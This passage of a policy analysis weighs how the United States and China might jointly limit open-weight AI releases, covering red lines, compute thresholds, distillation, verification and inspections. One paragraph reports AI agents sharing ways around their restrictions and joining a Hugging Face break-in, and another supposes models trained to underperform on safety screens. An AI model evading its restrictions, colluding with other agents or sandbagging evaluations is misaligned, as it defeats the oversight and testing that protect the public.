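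On biology, they ask developers of open models to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but admit that this will not be enough in the long run. They also say that only vetted users should have access to the most dangerous biological abilities until defences improve. Taken literally, that would forbid publishing the weights of any model with those abilities.

The London statement says the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. But it calls for each leading country to build its own testing capacity, and it does not propose an international body to approve releases.

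### Singapore, the Global Call and other channels

In May 2026, the Singapore government brought together more than 100 participants from 13 countries to agree on priorities for safety research. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed in a personal capacity. The resulting document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and others, 2026), calls the management of open-weight misuse "a shared international interest". It recommends testing before release what a model could do if someone deliberately retrained it for harm. It also suggests that sharing carefully defined risk thresholds might be in rivals' own interest.

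Policy was outside the scope of the Singapore meeting, so the document does not address who should decide whether a model is released. None of the listed contributors came from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu, which publish several of the strongest open models.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also convenes Track 2 dialogues. Through another channel, the World Internet Conference, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led work on *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Alibaba Cloud and Chinese state telecoms companies contributed to it.

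The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, is a public campaign rather than a dialogue. It asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, a deadline they now look certain to miss. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the campaign's workshops converged on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, offensive hacking, lethal autonomous weapons, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These areas overlap with the Beijing list, but they are topics for rules and do not specify limits.

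### What rivals can share safely

Sharing safety research can help a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks of joint work: it might advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or let the rival plant a hidden flaw in shared software. They assess four kinds of cooperation against these risks.

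| Area | Main risk | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | A partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Easier |
| Shared protocols and best practices | A country bends the standards to suit its own companies | Easier |
| Shared computing and software | A partner uses them to build stronger models | Harder |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | The tests reveal secrets, or ways to get more out of a model | Harder |

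The practical risk with tests is that the methods evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance can also improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which evaluators found useful and developers later built into their products.

This complicates any limit on open release, because such a limit depends on these tests. The two countries could still share the rules for running a test and judging the result while keeping the questions secret.

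### Turning a red line into a release threshold

Red lines describe outcomes that nobody wants, but officials need release thresholds to decide whether to approve a particular model. Many companies have written thresholds for their own models since the Seoul summit of 2024, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes, but the American and Chinese governments have no shared thresholds.

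A threshold for biology based on the Beijing line on weapons of mass destruction might read: "A developer may publish a model's weights only if a government laboratory has retrained the model on biological data for a month and shown that it still does not double a novice's chance of completing a set list of laboratory tasks, compared with using the internet alone." The two governments could argue about nearly every phrase.

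Testing a model against a threshold for novices covers only part of the danger. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* warns that AI could also help people design pathogens worse than any in nature. A study of novices would not detect that risk, so a separate test would be needed to measure how much a model helps experts.

Laboratory trials are also slow. The trial by Hong and colleagues lasted eight weeks, while Moonshot published the weights of its last two flagship models within 12 days of launch. The Venice statement suggests limiting the delay by testing most models lightly and testing thoroughly only those that cross an early-warning threshold. But AI agents already beat the median expert on some computer-based biology tasks, so a low threshold would require laboratory trials for almost every frontier model.

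If 5 per cent of novices succeed with the internet alone, evaluators would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a model that doubles this rate. Those groups would be over five times as large as the ones Hong and colleagues had.

The governments would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. If the limit were a twofold increase in success on a typical task, the models in the trial by Hong and colleagues would pass on its best estimate, a 1.4-fold increase. But the plausible range reached 2.62, so they would fail if the developer had to rule out a doubling. The signatories in Beijing put that burden on developers, so the models would fail under their principle.

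Testing a model only as its developer supplies it would miss what people can do by modifying its weights. But evaluators with unlimited data and computing power could make almost any model dangerous, so almost none would pass. The two governments would have to agree on how much money, time and data to assume an attacker has. They would also need a safety margin, since users will have better tools a year later.

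Each government would probably insist on testing its own country's models. The two could first check that their methods agree by each testing the same public model, such as Kimi K3, and comparing only the verdicts. If one laboratory passed the model and the other failed it, the governments would learn that their procedures differed before relying on them. Agreement on this test would not prove that either side tested later models honestly. Methods that let an outsider confirm an audit's result without seeing the model could help with that, but they are still immature.

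The governments might need to announce only which models they had approved for release. Any model that appeared online without approval would be an obvious breach, and a model that its developer meant to keep private would not need to be announced. Publishing a list of the models that failed would tell thieves which weights were worth stealing.

More precision would not remove every disagreement. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself. He was talking about self-improving AI, but the same is true here. For example, growing cells in a dish is easy to score but is a long way from making a weapon.

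Scientists could settle much of this list without their governments, including the tasks, the number of participants and the retraining method, but only governments can decide how much risk to accept and what happens to a developer that releases a model above that limit.

### Influence, independence and leaks

The signatories may lack influence. The Chinese side seems better connected. In Beijing, scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by one of the participating organisations. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported that Hinton also met Chinese officials privately in July 2025. IDAIS describes no comparable meetings with senior American officials, and several of its best-known Western members work in Canada or Britain. The present American administration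 rejects global governance of AI, so the talks probably have the least effect in Washington.

Another doubt is whether the Chinese participants can speak freely. Some work for state bodies, and Fu Ying spent her career in the foreign ministry. Pugwash had the same problem. The Soviet government tried to direct its delegation, one Soviet participant was a KGB agent, and critics in the West called the scientists unwitting assets of Soviet policy. But official monitoring gave Soviet leaders another way to hear the American arguments, so a participant close to the government may be more useful for carrying messages, even if less candid.

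The talks could also leak useful knowledge, as Bucknall and colleagues warn. The published IDAIS statements contain nothing that would help anyone build a better model or a weapon, so the risk lies in private discussion and any joint testing that follows. Participants can reduce it by discussing protocols but not test questions or methods for getting better performance from a model.

No public evidence shows that the dialogues changed either government's policy. President Xi's call in July 2026 for better measures against loss of control resembles the scientists' language. But MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) traces China's willingness to discuss global AI governance back to at least 2017, six years before the first dialogue.

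Companies have come closer to doing what the scientists asked. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 and Moonshot filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro, both within months of the London statement. But both companies also had commercial and political reasons to look careful while Beijing was considering export controls, and neither is known to have credited the dialogues.

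## What could lead either government to accept limits it does not set alone?

A serious incident could quickly make both governments want a shared limit, but each would also need a way to stop its own companies from publishing models, which China is building and the United States is not. The governments would also give up less by accepting limits, or have less need for them, if the two countries' models were equally good, if open release became less valuable, or if users could not remove a model's safeguards. None of these changes would give either government much reason to obey an international veto on releases.

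### A serious incident

Rivals sometimes cooperate quickly after a shock. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), gives the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as examples. If investigators traced an attack that hurt both countries to a downloaded model, both governments would probably expect more harm from open release than they had before. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) predicts that such incidents will cause a public backlash in both countries, and warns that rules each country makes alone will become harder to align.

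Hackers already use Chinese models. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models against Asian organisations. State-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI, according to *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Neither case led to a joint limit. DeepSeek also sells access to its models, so such attacks don't prove that publishing the weights made them possible.

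Another incident like the most striking ones of 2026 would do little to strengthen the case for limits on publishing model weights, because those incidents involved closed models. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, reports that OpenAI's agents posted about 18,000 messages on a defunct German software wiki, sharing ways around their restrictions. Nearly 700 agents later took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face used an open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, to contain the attack, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, argues that closed models are not inherently safer.

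An incident could also make the two governments less willing to cooperate. If criminals used a Chinese model to attack only American hospitals, Washington might ban Chinese models, and Beijing might deny that the model made a difference. An incident that harmed both countries would be more likely to lead to agreement, probably on advance notice of releases (step 1) or a common threshold (step 3), because governments can adopt either faster than they can build an inspectorate. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a notification system for AI incidents that the two governments could build on.

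### Parity and the value of open release

If Chinese closed models matched American ones, Chinese companies would have less need to publish weights to find users. A shared threshold (step 3) would then burden the two countries more equally. On one general index, the best open Chinese model is already only about three months behind American closed models.

A remark by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggests that a narrower gap might make Washington less willing to talk. He told CNBC in May 2026 that the two governments could have "wholesome discussions" about AI because "we are in the lead", according to Clawdbytes (2026). He doubted that they would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead. He was describing a Chinese lead, not parity, and negotiators like to say that they negotiate from strength, but his remark is still a reason to doubt that parity alone would help.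 A shortage of chips could also keep Chinese companies publishing their models after they had caught up.

Bessent said the talks were meant to keep powerful AI away from terrorists, ransomware groups and other malicious non-state actors. To achieve that aim, the talks would have to cover open release, since any of these groups can download an openly released model.

Open release could also become less valuable. Alibaba and Meta already keep their best models closed. If Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek did the same, Beijing would lose little by banning the publication of frontier weights. The ban would still stop a newcomer from publishing a dangerous model to win users.

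Developers may also find it harder to reach customers abroad. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* argues that cross-border access to models cannot continue without security guarantees, because each government will otherwise bar the other's models as unsafe. It cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter. Beijing therefore has a commercial reason to accept joint testing (step 2), since a test that both governments recognised might protect Chinese developers' market.

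### Licensing in both countries

A government that can refuse a licence can offer to keep certain models private if its rival does the same, and the rival has some reason to believe that companies will comply. China's draft export rules would give Beijing this power over the largest models, but Washington has no equivalent power.

Neither government has a body clearly in charge of judging how dangerous a model is. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release. President Trump's June 2026 order began a classified process for evaluating models' hacking ability, but the process is voluntary and incomplete. In China, at least eight state bodies have a stake in the subject, but none has clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. MOFCOM might therefore be able to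 block releases without any body to advise it on which ones to block.

The United States could acquire a licensing power for domestic reasons. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, calls for mandatory safety tests for every model, wherever it comes from. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory reviews will be ineffective unless the government can ban models that fail. Such a law would avoid the administration's main objection to global rules because it would not require Washington to accept international authority. It would still have to survive a First Amendment challenge.

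If both governments licensed releases, they could apply a common threshold (step 3) and perhaps later let inspectors check how each issued licences (step 4). This looks like the most promising route to a lasting agreement, though it depends on Congress as much as on diplomacy.

### Safeguards that users cannot remove

Governments would have less need to keep a model's weights private if its safeguards survived whatever users did to it. Current safeguards do not, and Özcan and colleagues note that users sometimes weaken them by accident while fine-tuning a model.

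Removing dangerous material from the data before training may work better. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute filtered out text relevant to biological weapons and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. But that much retraining takes only about nine hours on one Nvidia H100, an advanced AI chip, so a determined group could do far more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that a user gave them.

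Better safeguards would leave the two governments fewer models to argue about, though they would not lead them to accept an arbiter. The two countries could then limit themselves to jointly testing whether the safeguards on a few models held (step 2).

### What the main designs ask for

The most modest design is joint testing. As a first step towards it, Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes that the two countries share methods for testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. It calls talks on this "delicate but doable".

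Others want matching limits that each state applies to itself. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes two versions. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants an agreement with some constraints on Chinese AI and "modest constraints" on American abilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants both governments to define red lines on issues such as hacking, biosecurity and model theft. The article argues that both proposals go beyond what the next phase of talks can reasonably achieve.

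Under Belfield's plan for internationally certified national licensing, inspectors would need access to the large computing sites where companies train and run their models.

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), go further by proposing that American and Chinese inspectors be present for each training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations and approve it in writing. Either country's inspectors could refuse. Developers would have to show the treaty's technical body all their training code and data. Governments would also restrict research into better training methods, since developers could otherwise build stronger models within the same limits. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium.

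| Design | What the United States would give up | What China would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing (step 2) | Some secrecy about its tests and models | The same, and releases within days of launch |
| Matching thresholds (step 3) | Its developers' freedom to publish any model | Its largest free models, which undercut American products |
| Licensing with inspection (step 4) | Its policy against mandatory licensing, and secrecy about its data centres | Secrecy about how many advanced chips it has and where they came from |
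| MIRI's treaty (close to step 5) | Its lead, and new frontier training | The chance to overtake, and new frontier training |

Inspection may be harder for China to accept than for the United States, even if the same rules applied to both countries. The United States has accused Moonshot of using Nvidia servers that were subject to American export controls. An inspector counting chips to verify an AI agreement could also find evidence for American sanctions. The two governments would probably have to agree beforehand not to use inspection findings for sanctions.

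### A shared threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations

Suppose both governments require a safety review before anyone publishes a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule is simple, and both governments have used this threshold. The United States used it in a rule it later abandoned, and China uses it in its current draft. Scher and colleagues estimate the training compute for the first two models below. Meta reported the figure for Llama, and the last two models are hypothetical.

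| Model | Training operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4% |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 5% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 38% |
| A Chinese model with 3 trillion parameters, 60 billion in use at a time | 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 14% |
| A small distilled model | 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.2% |

None of these models would need a review. The rule would apply only to the largest training runs, such as xAI's run for Grok 3, which by outside estimates was several times the threshold. American companies probably do most of these runs, since they have far more chips than their Chinese rivals. Those companies seldom publish the weights of their best models, so reviews before publication would be rare.

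A developer could use distillation to avoid the rule. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and keeps it private. It then uses that model to write answers totalling a trillion fragments of text, and trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment, so the small model needs 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup>. If the large model uses 200 billion parameters at a time, writing the answers takes another 4 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Together, these two steps use less than 1 per cent of the threshold, yet the small model may have learned much of what the large one could do in the subjects the answers covered.

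The two governments could close this gap by counting the large model's compute towards the small one's total, but they would then have to know where every developer's training data came from. A company that had copied a rival's model through false accounts would be unlikely to declare it, so an arbiter would often have to decide cases without hard evidence. In September, for example, OpenAI linked part of a distillation campaign against its models to Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026).

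A lower threshold would cover the distilled model, but also many harmless ones. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which 16 H100s can perform in about a week. They also cite research showing that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today could be matched in three years with about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, and the threshold would have to fall to that level to cover the new model.

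A capability test would cover a dangerous model of any size, but evaluators would need a quick screen to decide which models to test thoroughly. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models in a year, of which ten are dangerous, and the screen flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 5 per cent of the others. Evaluators would have to test nearly 60 models thoroughly and would still miss one dangerous model. Developers might also train a model to do badly on the screen, so evaluators would have to retrain some models themselves, as attackers would.

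The two measures work best together because a compute threshold can alert governments before training starts, and the results of a capability test can then determine whether the company may publish the model.

### Checking that the other side complies

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks: confirming that the computing work a country declares is what it says it is, and confirming that it has no large undeclared computing sites. They describe six methods that could each provide evidence separately:

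- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips do;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors, such as power meters, combined with rerunning part of the declared work;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- spying by national intelligence agencies.

The last three methods need little new technology, but their reliability is uncertain. A whistleblower programme, for example, depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The first three could be more precise, but a determined state could probably evade them until engineers make substantial progress. An earlier MIRI study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argues that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for missing technology. Inspections would make verification possible sooner, but they require the access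 that governments are least willing to give.

These methods are meant to detect training runs that use thousands of chips for months. The small distilled model in the example would take about five days to train on 1,000 H100s, so inspectors could easily miss it. Under an agreement on publishing, inspectors would do better to watch the companies that own the strongest models, since a dangerous small model would most likely be distilled from one of them.

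It is easy to check that a developer has released the same model that evaluators approved. The evaluators can record a digital fingerprint of the approved file, and anyone who downloads the published file can check that it matches. This does not establish whether the test was conducted honestly.

### Third countries and anonymous uploads

Lawfare noted that in June, two days after Washington restricted Anthropic's models, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Rio's model suggests that many releases in other countries depend on Chinese or American weights, so limiting the release of those weights would restrict what others could build. But a limit would not affect weights already public.

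A pact between the two powers would therefore delay other countries from catching up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing stronger models, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about others, they think the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The delay might be shorter if the two countries limited only the publishing of model weights, because others could learn from the models they sold.

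The two governments could lengthen that delay by selling advanced chips only to countries that applied the same limits, as Belfield proposes. They could also exclude a company that published a prohibited model from their markets. Scher and colleagues would start with sanctions and visa bans, and would allow states to disrupt a foreign project if those failed. Few governments would threaten such action to stop a free download. Chip controls would not work indefinitely either. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI.

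An anonymous upload is harder to deal with than an official release. In 2023, someone posted Meta's first Llama model online after the company had shared it with approved researchers. Under an international agreement, a state could leak a model deliberately and blame a thief, and the other state would find it hard to know whether to retaliate. Investigators could often tell whose model it was by comparing it with the original, but not who had leaked it. The two governments could reduce this problem by setting common security standards for unpublished weights and requiring companies to report thefts immediately.

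Tech Policy Press quotes the AI writer Tony Peng's objection that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. He is right that nobody could remove every copy, but the largest models are hard to run. Kimi K3's weights take up slightly more than the 1.28 terabytes of memory in sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If hosting companies in both countries refused to run a prohibited model of that size, many small criminal groups could not use it at full speed. Pressure on hosts would do little to stop a distilled model with 30 billion parameters, which could fit in 15 gigabytes and run on a good home computer.

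### Objections to shared limits

Some critics fear that an arbiter would protect the companies and countries already in front. They have a good case against a body that could forbid any frontier release, because each refusal would leave companies that sell closed models with less competition from free ones. MIRI's draft treaty would also entrench the position of the United States and China by giving each a veto. Countries without a frontier developer could lose their best chance of running a strong model on their own machines. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open weights would mean for such countries' digital sovereignty.

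An arbiter would have few chances to protect anyone's market share if it could refuse only models that substantially help with biological weapons, and had to publish its rules and review them regularly. Other countries would also need a say in the rules and some way to get safe versions of the models the arbiter refused.

Other critics think the benefits of openness outweigh its risks. The companies that signed the July letter on open weights stress competition and defence against cyberattacks. Özcan and colleagues cite a study which found that open-source software contributes about 2.2 per cent of national income in the long run, but they admit that evidence on open AI models is limited. Even if open models brought benefits that large, a rule that stopped only a few releases a year would preserve most of them. The critics' argument is much stronger against a limit on hacking ability, which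 could cover almost every good programming model.

By contrast, Scher and colleagues worry that anything short of a binding agreement will fail. They think an AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction no matter who built it, so even one country or company that kept developing one would put everyone at risk. They accept that their treaty would give up useful technology, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets.

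If they are right about the danger, a limit on publishing would not be enough, because a closed model could escape too. Their argument is therefore mainly about whether companies should train such models at all. A partial agreement could still help against misuse of models that companies have already built, by delaying criminals' access while others prepared defences. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, which the two governments could adopt without agreeing on how likely extinction is.
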